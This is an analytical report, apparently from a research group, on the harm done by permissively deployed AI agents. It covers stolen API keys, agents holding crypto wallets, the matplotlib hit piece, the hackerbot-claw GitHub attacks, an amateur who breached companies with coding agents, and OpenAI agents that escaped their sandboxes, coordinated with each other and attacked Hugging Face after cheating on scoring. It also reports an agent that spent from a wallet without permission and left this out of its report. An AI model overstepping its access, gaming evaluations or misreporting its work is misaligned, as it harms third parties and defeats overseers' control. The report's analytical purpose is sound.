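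The biggest documented bills also come from companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that in 2026 Mandiant, Google's security business, responded to thefts of AI access from financial, retail, technology and transport companies. Some victims lost more than $100,000 in a day, and total losses reached $1 million at some of them. A bank can probably survive a $1 million bill, but the Mexican company said it couldn't survive one for $82,000. Small deployers' keys may allow less total spending but still be much more likely to leave someone else with an unpaid bill.

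An account's current limits don't always stop someone who steals its key. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* describes a case from May 2026 in which an attacker with a stolen cloud key was at first blocked from using AI models. The attacker gave the account more permissions, then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. An agent whose key can change permissions could do the same, so its access includes everything the key could enable, even if the deployer has enabled none of it.

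### What $1,000 of computing can do

A deployer can also rent computers directly and run a model on them. Suppose a hobbyist has $1,000 and rents an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, for $2.50 an hour. Prices vary, so this is only an illustration. The money buys 400 hours. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format often used for training, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that:

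400 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁰ operations

Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. That is about 35,000 times as much computing, so renting the chips alone would cost around $35 million. At $1 an hour, they would still cost about $14 million, excluding staff, data and failed attempts. Hobbyists can't train a frontier model this way, so that part of the reassurance is correct.

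Running a model that someone else has trained is much cheaper. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) that it processes. Take an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, which can fit on one H100, and suppose it uses only 10% of the chip's speed, since generating text is less efficient than training. The number of tokens the hobbyist gets for $1,000 is

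(400 × 3,600 × 10¹⁴) ÷ (2 × 30 × 10⁹) = 2.4 billion

If an agent processes 2,000 tokens per action, that pays for 1.2 million actions. The hobbyist could run 50 agents, each acting once a minute, for more than two weeks.

Those agents would be weaker than the best ones. The leading open-weight models are usually much too large for one H100, and if a model needed eight, the $1,000 would last only 50 hours. Access to a top model can cost even more. The thief who made 500,000 calls ran up a bill of nearly $1 million for the victim, or about $2 per call. At that price, $1,000 would pay for about 500 calls.

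A lack of capital won't stop a deployer with 50 agents from sending thousands of messages or trying thousands of stolen passwords, though the agents don't make the deployer dangerous if they are all working in a sandbox. In September 2026, Google reported that an attacker had used a group of agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours. The system consisted of an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and some instruction files, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The attacker ran the campaign from a company's cloud systems after breaking into them, and so didn't have to provide all of the infrastructure.

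This attacker wanted to steal credentials, whereas a permissive deployer usually just wants a job done. The case is evidence of how much agents can do on a small budget, but not of how often careless people cause such harm by accident.

### Models that strangers can't use

AI companies don't sell all their models' abilities to everyone. OpenAI restricts the strongest cybersecurity functions of GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, to selected testers. Anthropic sells one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards, so two customers can use the same model but have access to different abilities.

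These limits are the best example of companies deliberately keeping dangerous access from unvetted people, whether or not they have money. Security practitioners can apply to use OpenAI's more permissive models through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. In April 2026, OpenAI announced that members would have to log in with passkeys or physical security keys, according to IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*. This makes it much harder to take over a member's account with a stolen password, but it wouldn't by itself protect an API key that a member had left in a file.

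Criminals already sell access to ordinary versions of leading models, at discounts of up to 97%. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the account. A service called Jet Night charges about $60 a month for what it claims is unlimited access to the most advanced models. But a stolen account only has the access its owner had, so these sales don't show that anyone can buy the restricted versions.

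Restrictions on hacking ability also do little to prevent many accidents. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database with a single command was using Claude Opus 4.6, a model anyone could pay for. A more capable model might have been less dangerous there if it had checked which volume it was deleting. Model restrictions matter most when the harm requires rare skill, such as finding an unknown flaw in a bank's software to break in.

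The restrictions will also lose their effect if open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, put two leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If that gap also applies to Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, a model with similar cyber skills could become available for anyone to download between January and April 2027.

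That date is uncertain because both estimates come from earlier models, and the gap might be longer for Astra's most unusual abilities. Companies could also use the extra months to fix flaws that the new models find, which would make the same skills less dangerous by the time everyone has them. A small business that hasn't updated its software in a year wouldn't get that benefit.

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't see what they use it for or block their accounts. Techzine reports that Google found a hacking group it links to China running such models on compromised servers to avoid monitoring by AI providers. Users can also remove a model's safeguards by training it further. The hobbyist's $1,000 would pay to train the 30-billion-parameter model on about 3 billion tokens, assuming six operations per parameter for each token, and removing safeguards usually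 takes far fewer tokens than that.

Most people who want to run a large open-weight model have to rent the chips, so cloud companies could check who their customers are. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identities of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. The proposed reporting rule applied to training, so it wouldn't cover a hobbyist who rented one H100 to run 50 agents. An identity check might deter someone planning a crime, and it would help victims identify whom to sue, though customers who pay in cryptocurrency can be harder to trace. But a permissive deployer with a valid passport would pass the check, and the provider still wouldn't know which passwords the agents had.

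## Crypto wallets controlled by agents

Google can cancel a stolen Gemini key because every key belongs to an account that Google runs. Banks can similarly refuse or delay a customer's payment, and can sometimes get the money back. A crypto wallet works without an account of this kind. It has an address, which anyone can send money to, and a private key, a secret number that signs payments. The computers that maintain the blockchain (the public record of who owns what) check that the signature is valid and that the wallet has enough money, but not who signed the payment or whether they meant to. The payment then goes through, usually within minutes.

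*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever has a wallet's key controls its money, even if they aren't a verified person. This makes wallets convenient for software, which has no identity documents to show a bank. It also makes mistakes hard to fix, because someone who pays the wrong address can usually only ask for the money back. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) recounts that stopping a single program called The DAO in 2016 required a disputed change to the entire Ethereum network.

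### Holding the key or having an allowance

The simplest way to give an agent a wallet is to put the private key in a file the agent can read. The agent can then send away everything in the wallet. A safer way is for the deployer or a wallet company to keep the key and run software that signs only payments within set limits. If a wallet holds $5,000 and the limit is $20 a day, the agent can lose at most $140 in a week. If the agent is only told to spend no more than $20 a day, it can still spend more.

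Some developers instead make sure that only the agent can use the key. They run the agent in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor where it can generate a key that nobody else, including the deployer, can extract. This protects the key from thieves, but the deployer can't use the key to move the money to safety if the agent starts wasting it.

Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* compares OpenClaw with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which blocks bank transfers altogether. OpenClaw users can let their agent make financial transactions, and the software doesn't require anyone to approve them.

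### Paying for things with x402

x402, which the crypto exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025, is a payment scheme for software. An agent asks a website for something, such as a weather forecast, and the site replies with a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. A company called a facilitator checks the signature and records the payment on the blockchain, and the site sends the forecast. The buyer needs no account or API key.

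The most careful count is *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), from the blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs. Hodge started with every payment through known x402 facilitators on three blockchains since May 2025, then removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. An agent's payment looks the same as an ordinary script's on the blockchain, so he used a loose test and a strict test to estimate how much of the rest came from agents.

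| x402 payments, May 2025 to September 2026 | Value |
|---|---|
| All payments | $52.7 million |
| Likely purchases | $25.6 million |
| Possibly from agents (loose test, 7.5%) | about $1.9 million |
| Probably from agents (strict test, 0.6%) | about $150,000 |

Even the loose test gives a worldwide average of only about $120,000 a month. x402 isn't clearly growing. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that monthly volume fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026, and that many wallets still require a person to approve payments.

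So agents probably haven't done much financial damage through x402 so far. But both of Hodge's tests count only payers whose payments average less than a dollar, so they would miss an agent that made one very large payment. His data also leave out ordinary transfers between wallets, and the best-known loss happened through one of those.

### The deployer's own money

In February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an OpenClaw agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet containing $50,000, an X account and access to trading services, and told it to have fun. Strangers soon created a memecoin (a crypto token that people buy mostly to speculate) in the agent's name. They gave the agent's wallet 5% of the tokens and a fee from every trade. The agent started buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the tokens at a time and giving them to people who begged for money on X.

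*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which Pash published as pashpashpash, explains what went wrong. The agent's session crashed because a tool's name was longer than 200 characters. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old messages, which showed its habit of giving away tokens but not how many it already had. When someone asked for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought about $300 worth of tokens, checked its balance, mistook all 52 million tokens in the wallet for the ones it had just bought, and sent them all.

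The crypto news site ForkLog reports another theory, from a user on X, that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but misread the number as 52.439 million. Estimates of the loss also differ. Pash says it was roughly $450,000, and OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) says $441,000. According to ForkLog, the tokens were worth about $250,000 when the agent sent them, and their price then rose. The recipient probably couldn't have sold them for any of these amounts, because selling 5% of the token's total supply at once would have pushed the price down.

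This case partly supports the idea that the most permissive users have the least dangerous access. The agent couldn't send more than the wallet held, whereas a thief with a stolen API key can run up a bill far larger than the owner's savings.

But Pash put in $50,000, and the agent gave away several times that because strangers had added to the wallet without asking him. He still didn't end up poorer, because people found the mistake funny and traded the memecoin more, which brought in more fees, and the wallet soon held over $300,000. Traders paid those fees, and some of them presumably lost money.

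The agent could also cause harm by spending money successfully. Later that day, it paid strangers $500 each to do tasks it had made up. One of them, a man in Utah, climbed an unnamed peak in the snow. If he had fallen, the harm could have been far greater than $500, and a cap on the agent's spending wouldn't have made his injuries less severe.

### Other people's money

A hobbyist whose agent trades with friends' money has the same custody problem as PocketOS. The agent can't lose more than the friends deposited, but it can send all of it away in one payment, and there is no backup to restore.

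The best data on agents and other people's money come from *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a study of crypto projects that present themselves as AI investment agents. It examined 11 agent treasuries (the wallets that hold a project's money) on the Solana blockchain and the 925,323 people who had bought the related tokens. The token holders lost $191.7 million, an average of about $207 each, while the treasuries were up by more than $30 million on paper.

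Most of this loss came from people buying tokens whose price later fell, by an average of 93% from its peak, rather than from agents trading badly. Most projects in the wider survey had no agent making its own trades, and developers said that most agents on one large platform had only "basic API integrations". Some tokens had a total market value more than 10,000 times the money the agent managed, so even excellent trading couldn't have justified the price.

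The net loss is also much smaller than the amount of money that changed hands. The top 1% of profitable wallets made $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all gains. Total gains were therefore about $2.2 billion, and if the figures cover the same people, the losing wallets lost about $2.4 billion.

This is strong evidence that small projects can use the idea of an AI agent to attract a lot of strangers' money. It is much weaker evidence about permissive deployers, because the buyers would have lost just as much if a person had approved every trade. It also shows that an agent's balance can be a poor measure of how much other people could lose, since a buyer can lose everything they paid for a token even if the agent's treasury is almost empty.

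### Money that nobody gave the agent

An agent might also spend from a wallet it found. On June 26, 2026, an OpenAI research model was updating a crypto trading app and needed tokens to test it on Sepolia, a practice version of Ethereum. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model failed to get free tokens, then used a funded wallet without permission. The tokens had little real value, so the harm was trivial. But the model also left the spending out of its report, according to *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026), so someone who checked only the report wouldn't have known about it.

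If a freelancer's agent did the same with a client's private key left in a project folder, it could spend real money.

An agent with its own wallet can also reach money in smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold money and pay it out according to their code. Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that agents with access to these contracts could cause new kinds of harm. Anyone who can pay a small fee can usually send instructions to a contract, and if its code has a serious flaw, they may be able to take everything in it. An agent with $20 could therefore steal $1 million from a flawed contract, even though nobody had trusted it with that money.

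Whether searching for such flaws pays depends on the chance q that the agent can exploit a contract, the amount V it could take and the cost c of checking one contract. The search is profitable on average if

qV > c

Suppose, using invented numbers, that checking a contract costs $2 and a successful theft brings in $50,000 on average. The search is then profitable if the agent can exploit more than one contract in 25,000. If models become half as expensive to run, that threshold falls to one in 50,000.

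Most of the permissive deployers wouldn't set out to steal, but some tell an agent to make money without saying how. Qu and colleagues warn that such an agent might find that illegal activity pays best, though they don't report a case of an agent switching to it by itself. A developer can also use an agent to check a contract before putting money in it. At the invented price, this would cost the developer $2, while a thief would have to check thousands of contracts to find one worth robbing.

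### Agents that pay for themselves

A hobbyist's agent normally stops running when the hobbyist stops paying the bills. But some companies accept crypto for computing and model access, so an agent with a wallet could in principle pay them itself and keep running after its deployer loses interest. If it then harmed someone, the provider might have no identified customer to warn or sue.

Qu and colleagues set out what this would take. The agent's expected revenue has to cover its operating costs:

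E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

The last term is the money the agent wastes on failed attempts. An agent that meets this condition still depends on a host, which can switch off the machine no matter how much money is in the wallet. To survive that, the agent would have to start new copies of itself elsewhere faster than people could shut them down.

The first condition is already difficult to meet. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's claim that an agent wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model that costs about $1 an hour to run, or about $168 for a week nonstop. That would leave the agent about $32 a week for everything else, if the blog income lasted. In a 2025 test of complete freelance jobs, the agent Manus succeeded at about 2.5%. Newer agents may do much better, but they also need to earn more than they spend.

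The best-documented attempt is Spore.fun, an experiment that began in December 2024. Each agent launched a memecoin and paid for its computing from the proceeds. An agent could create offspring if its coin's total value reached $500,000, and had to shut itself down if the coin didn't reach that value in time. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) counts 13 offspring over four further generations. By May 2025, only the original agent was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet.

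That agent had enough money to pay for its own computing, but it wasn't independent. Its developers had a kill switch, and they changed the launch process when automated traders kept buying up new coins and ruining the launches. X could also have suspended the account it needed to promote its coin. And its money came from speculators excited about the experiment, a source of income that wouldn't work for thousands of ordinary agents.

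Later examples are even less convincing. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* describes a Japanese project that gave six agents $600 each and supposedly walked away. Five ran out of money, and the sixth, Sami, was still running after five months. But a post under the name sami describes being "given" monitoring software on the fourth day, so someone seems to have been helping. According to the post, the cost of keeping the agent running was 85% of its early budget.

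Another project, Automaton, advertises an agent that needs no human operator and stops existing if it can't pay. Its creator, Sigil, wrote about buying more servers for the project's cloud service. If the agents run on those servers, Sigil can presumably turn them off.

No agent in these examples clearly supported itself outside a demonstration, and Qu and colleagues acknowledge that fully self-sovereign agents don't exist yet. In a June 2026 survey by the crypto research group IC3, more than two dozen researchers similarly judged several popular claims, including that wallets make AI autonomous, to be either false in their strong form or unsupported, according to Coin Insider's *Crypto and AI Are Far From Meaningful Integration, IC3 Survey Concludes*. Qu and colleagues still expect falling costs to make some narrow kinds of work profitable, and they think controls by cloud companies and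 governments can make self-sovereign agents rarer but can't rule them out.

### Limits, custodians and frozen money

Spending limits are probably the most useful protection, because they block a transfer before the money is gone. A limit of $500 per transfer would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's mistake without affecting most of its usual gifts. But the deployer usually chooses the limit, and someone who finds approvals annoying may set it very high.

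A regulated custodian, a company that holds the key for its customers, can check customers' identities and refuse suspicious payments, which restores much of the protection a bank provides. Deployers can also avoid crypto. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* notes that several payment companies already let agents buy things through ordinary payment networks or bank accounts.

Rules written for people may not fit agents well, though. Wu (2026) writes in *Where AI meets blockchain* that regulators didn't anticipate software making transactions with no human involved. Hodge finds a similar problem with x402 payments, which are too small to trigger most checks on value but so frequent that they would trigger most checks on volume, and which nobody reviews between the agent's signature and the payment.

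Blockchains are public, so anyone can follow stolen money from one address to the next. Exchanges that identify their customers can then help police find a thief who tries to turn crypto into dollars. But an address doesn't show who owns it, and few people use the registries where they can declare that they own an agent. An agent that buys computing power directly with crypto also doesn't need to use an exchange.

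Freezing the money may work better. Hodge found that 99.6% of the value paid through x402 was in USDC, a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar. Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze the tokens at any address without the private key. An agent could switch to a currency that nobody can freeze, such as bitcoin, but it would have to find sellers who accept that currency, and nearly every x402 merchant in Hodge's data asks for USDC.

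## Harm to strangers that needs no privileged account

Even if a deployer withholds passwords, billing accounts and wallets, an agent with internet access can, like anyone online, open a free account, publish a blog post, message people or propose changes to other people's software. Some agents have harmed strangers with only this access, and some have used it to gain more access.

### Reckless and malicious deployers

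A reckless deployer takes too little care to prevent harm but doesn't want anyone to get hurt. A malicious deployer wants the harm itself or something that requires it, such as stolen money. The reassurance is about reckless deployers, so examples of criminals using agents don't refute it.

If a criminal with an ordinary account breaks into a company's systems, that shows how much harm someone can do without starting with special access. It is much weaker evidence of how likely a hobbyist's agent is to cause harm, since the hobbyist hasn't told it to break into anything.

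It can be hard to tell which kind of deployer was responsible, because anyone whose agent has hurt someone has a reason to say they were running an experiment or doing research.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun used its own GitHub account to propose a small change that would make the library faster. Shambaugh rejected it because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners to learn from. He recounts what happened next in a series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

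The agent researched Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent argued that ego and fear of competition had motivated his decision. The post also contained claims the model had made up. The agent linked to the post from the discussion of the rejected change. It later published an apology but left the attack online.

The deployer eventually came forward anonymously. They said they set up the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find bugs, fix them, propose the changes and blog about its work. Most of their messages were five to ten words long, and when the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, they usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". They said they hadn't ordered the attack or read it before the agent published it.

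The agent also had a personality file that described it as a "scientific programming God", with instructions to stand its ground when it was right and to champion free speech. The file banned leaking private information and being obnoxious, and allowed everything else. Nothing in it mentioned attacking people. The agent could edit the file, and the deployer didn't know when some of these lines had appeared.

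If this is true, the deployer was about as permissive as anyone could be. They did run the agent in a sandbox with separate accounts so that it couldn't leak their personal data. Like the hobbyists who bought Mac Minis, they reduced their own risk but did nothing to protect the people the agent might write about.

Nobody was really held accountable for the attack. When the agent told the deployer about the complaints, the deployer replied that it should act more professionally and kept it running for another six days. After Shambaugh asked them to shut it down, they deleted the machine it ran on and with it most of the evidence about what had happened, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). Shambaugh had no name to give a lawyer, so the deployer's wealth made no difference.

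### Did the agent act on its own?

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without anyone directing it, a 20% chance that the deployer ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person pretending to be an AI wrote it.

The best evidence for the first explanation is the agent's activity on GitHub. Shambaugh found that it worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours after starting. It also wrote long, researched posts faster than a person could have. But the deployer could have messaged it at any point in those 59 hours. The deployer also had an obvious reason to play down their role, and the file they published could be fake.

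Shambaugh calls the choice between a few malicious people and many poorly supervised agents "a distinction with little difference". That is fair from the victim's point of view, but the distinction affects how reassuring it is that permissive users tend to give their agents less dangerous access. If the deployer ordered the attack, it was ordinary harassment with a new tool. By Shambaugh's estimate, there is about a three in four chance that it instead shows what a permissive deployer's agent can do to a stranger.

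The attack did some damage. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had read its post but not his. The news site Ars Technica then published an article with quotes attributed to him that an AI tool had invented, and had to withdraw it.

Shambaugh was also unusually well prepared. He knew immediately that the author was an AI agent and not an obsessive person who might come to his house. He had already removed his personal details from data brokers' records, and he had time to publish a reply the same day. Someone who had never heard of OpenClaw might have been frightened, and the post might have been the top search result for their name when they next applied for a job.

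In a passage quoted in 12 Grams of Carbon's *Tech Things*, Shambaugh worries about a worse, hypothetical case in which an agent works out from someone's social media accounts that they are having an affair and demands $10,000 to keep quiet. The agent wouldn't need a privileged account to do this, and it could send the same demand to thousands of people, including some who had done nothing wrong.

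### hackerbot-claw

On February 20, 2026, someone created a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw, according to the security company Pillar Security. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and included a request for cryptocurrency donations. The attacks began the next day.

*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), an investigation for the security company StepSecurity, found that the account of that name had attacked at least seven software projects in about ten days. Popular projects run automatic checks on changes that strangers propose. Some had set up these checks badly, which let the account misuse the projects' own privileges. A day-old account with no special access could therefore gain control over software that many other people relied on.

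| Project | What the account gained | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy, a security scanner | Full control of the project | Someone deleted years of releases and uploaded a suspicious add-on |
| awesome-go, a list of software with over 140,000 stars | A credential that could change the list | The project stayed intact |
| A scanner made by the software company DataDog | Apparently, the ability to run its own code | DataDog released emergency fixes within nine hours |
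| ambient-code/platform | Nothing | An AI reviewer rejected both attempts |

It isn't clear how many of the seven attacks worked. Sharma's post gives both "at least 4" and "at least 6", while Briefly's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* gives five. StepSecurity sells a product for blocking such attacks and advertises it throughout the post. The damage to Trivy is better established, because Sharma's account of it comes from a disclosure by Aqua Security, which makes Trivy.

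Thousands of organisations use Trivy to check their software for known flaws. The account stole a credential from the project and, 19 minutes later, used it to replace part of the front page with a joking message that the credential had been revoked and the project was safe. Whoever held the credential also made the project private, put an empty one in its place and uploaded the suspicious code editor extension. The extension was available for about 34 hours, according to Robert, a blogger who investigated the incident.

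Aqua Security removed the extension, restored the project and republished the latest version. It said people who had installed Trivy through package managers or container images should be unaffected. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an advisory circulated among open-source developers, rated the whole campaign high severity.

The owner was probably malicious, or else so reckless that the harm to the projects was about the same. The owner may have considered the agent's actions research, which would fit the message on Trivy's front page, but researchers who find a weakness normally report it privately, and deleting years of releases doesn't help anyone test security. The agent may also have been less autonomous than its profile claimed. Pillar Security found that the account regularly fetched instructions from a private file, which would have let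 a person change what the agent was doing.

### An amateur and 14 companies

In June 2026, the malware researchers at OALABS Research published a much more detailed record of a crime, *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. A man had broken into a server and was using it to run coding agents against other targets. The server's owner noticed, copied the man's working folder and gave it to the researchers. Their report is based on that folder, which contained more than 1,000 agent sessions and evidence that the intruder had breached at least 14 companies.

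He mostly used Claude Code and sometimes OpenAI's Codex. His instructions were often vague, such as "recon this", and the agent decided how to carry them out. It looked for weaknesses, wrote the software to exploit them, and collected data and login credentials from the companies. It also estimated how much money he could get for the data and ranked the companies in a report titled "Goldmine". The researchers concluded from his prompts that he lacked much of the technical skill the attacks required.

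The attacker had stolen the copy of Claude Code on the server from a software developer who used it to design websites. He broke into the developer's machine in February and copied everything on it. He kept other people's installations in the same folder. The developer had probably never thought of a web-design tool as dangerous access.

The models' safeguards did little to stop him. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that Claude flagged only nine policy violations in all those sessions and Codex only one. He got past most of these flags by claiming to be doing an authorised security test. Thousands of professionals truthfully say the same every day, so stricter refusals would also hinder people defending companies. Claude did refuse to help him steal data from the accounts of a particular person and their family, however he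 described the request, according to BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*.

His inexperience limited him more after the break-ins than during them. He tried and failed to steal about $4 million in cryptocurrency, and nothing in the logs confirms that he made any money. He also asked Claude to edit his CV, which contained his full name and location, and later confirmed his home internet address.

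These mistakes are partly why anyone knows about him. If he had run the agents on a machine he controlled, the researchers wouldn't have had his logs. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, has a larger collection of prompt histories, which also consists of files that hackers left exposed by accident. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that these hackers had all levels of skill. But both collections omit hackers who left no logs for researchers to find, and those hackers are probably better at making money from what they steal.

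### How much do defences, bans and a lack of skill help?

Someone could still argue that an agent without special access can't do much harm, because most targets are secure, platforms ban attackers, and amateurs make mistakes.

Most targets are probably secure against any particular attack. hackerbot-claw claimed to have scanned 47,391 projects, according to SC Media. If it got into between four and six of them, it succeeded with about one in 8,000 to one in 12,000. A person checking 20 projects a day would need six and a half years to get through the list. Ordinary scanning software could also check them quickly, but the agent could then adapt its attack to each project. Sharma counted five different techniques. When each attempt takes almost no effort, an attacker can do serious harm even with a success rate that would make a person give up.

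Good defences still made a large difference to individual targets. The AI reviewer that rejected the attack on ambient-code/platform spent 89 seconds and $0.39 on one of the two attempts. The project had also restricted what the reviewer could do, so the attack should have failed even if it had fooled the reviewer. Every affected project has since fixed its weaknesses, but Pillar Security says thousands of others still have them.

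Bans mostly come too late. GitHub removed hackerbot-claw's account, but the account was only a few days old and its owner could have replaced it. Model providers may not see enough to ban anyone. MJ Rathbun's deployer switched between several, so none saw everything the agent did. In the 14-company case, banning the account behind a stolen installation might have cut off an innocent developer. Restricting the most capable models wouldn't have helped with the break-ins either, because the amateur used Claude Opus 4.5, an ordinary commercial model, and hackerbot-claw claimed to use it too.

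Lack of skill limits attackers less than it used to. Anthropic (2026) describes individuals who each attacked several victims in campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. In the largest case by number of websites, investigated by the security company CloudSEK, an operator ran several coding agents with every approval turned off. The operator's files listed secret administrator accounts on more than 12,000 websites, created so that the operator could get back in. CloudSEK's findings don't establish how skilled this person was, so they are better evidence of scale than of what a beginner can do.

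None of this harm was close to catastrophic. Shambaugh kept his reputation, Trivy came back, and nobody has published the total cost to the 14 companies. The harm could have been much greater if the suspicious Trivy extension had stayed up for months, or if the amateur had known how to sell what he stole. Whoever controls a tool that thousands of organisations run automatically has a way into many of them at once.

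The worst cases also involved people who were malicious or close to it. The only deployer who was probably just reckless caused the least harm, which somewhat supports the reassurance. But an agent can break into a stranger's systems without its deployer wanting it to. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's models did this to three organisations during tests that should have been sealed off from the internet.

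## Permissive use inside large organisations and AI laboratories

The third premise of the reassurance is that deployers with large reach are careful. Banks, cloud companies and AI laboratories have more security staff and written policies than a hobbyist does. But one employee or a small team usually sets the agent running, and they may take much less care than the policies suggest.

### Personal agents on work machines

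An employee who installs OpenClaw on a work laptop chooses its settings alone, as a hobbyist would. The agent can do whatever the employee's account can do, which might include reading the company's code and customer records. A mistake could harm the company and its customers far more than the employee, who could lose their job.

Token Security found at least one unapproved OpenClaw user at 22% of its enterprise customers, which is still the best measure of how many companies this affects. If every customer had 1,000 employees who each decided independently whether to use it, about one user per 4,000 employees would produce that figure. At the same rate, a company with 10,000 employees would have a 92% chance of having at least one user.

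The real rate per employee is probably higher, because colleagues recommend software to each other and users cluster in some companies. Either way, a big company is more likely than a small one to have somebody running an agent without permission, even if its average employee is very careful.

Some companies responded with bans. Wired reported in February 2026 that a Meta executive had told his team to keep OpenClaw off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs. Such a threat gives employees more to lose, which should make most of them more careful. But it also gives anyone who ignores the ban a reason to hide the agent from the security staff who could limit what it does.

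Other companies looked for a safer way to use the software. According to Wired, the head of the software company Valere banned OpenClaw and then let a research team test it on an old computer. In March, Nvidia announced NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox with rules that a company can set. An approved agent gives employees less reason to install their own, and the company can see what the agent does. But the agent still needs access to the company's systems to be useful, so someone has to decide how much to give it.

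### Approved agents at Meta and Amazon

In March 2026, a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague had one of the company's agents analyse it. The Information reported that the agent posted an answer without the colleague's permission. The employee who had asked followed the advice, and for about two hours engineers could see company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that nobody had mishandled user data.

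The agent didn't need access to the data, because the employee who followed its advice could already change who saw it. Anyone who judged the agent only by its own permissions would have underestimated the harm it could cause. A person also had to act on the agent's answer before the harmful change could happen, which is the protection that approval requests are supposed to provide.

The other case comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, where engineers let the company's Kiro coding agent change a live system in December 2025. The agent deleted and recreated the system's environment, and the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that this caused a 13-hour disruption. Amazon blamed user error and said the disruption affected only one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one region of mainland China. Kiro asks for approval by default, but Amazon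 said the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

Amazon may be right that user error was the cause, since a person or an ordinary script with those permissions could have deleted the same environment. If so, the fault lies less with Kiro than with Amazon, because somebody at one of the world's largest cloud providers gave an agent too much access to a live system. The third premise assumes that such companies don't do this. Amazon afterwards required a second person to review this kind of access.

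### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

AI laboratories have the strongest models before anyone else, enough computing power to run thousands of agents at once, and the ability to switch off safeguards that their customers can't. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the sandboxes shared a service for installing software packages, and this service could reach the internet. Agents found flaws in it that let them get online. They also used it to leave messages for each other.

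METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, to OpenAI's offices to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and that roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

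The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes, took credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

Many agents were working on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Most of the agents had already got the answer they needed by cheating, but wrongly believed the scoring system would check how they got it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring. The attack didn't improve their scores.

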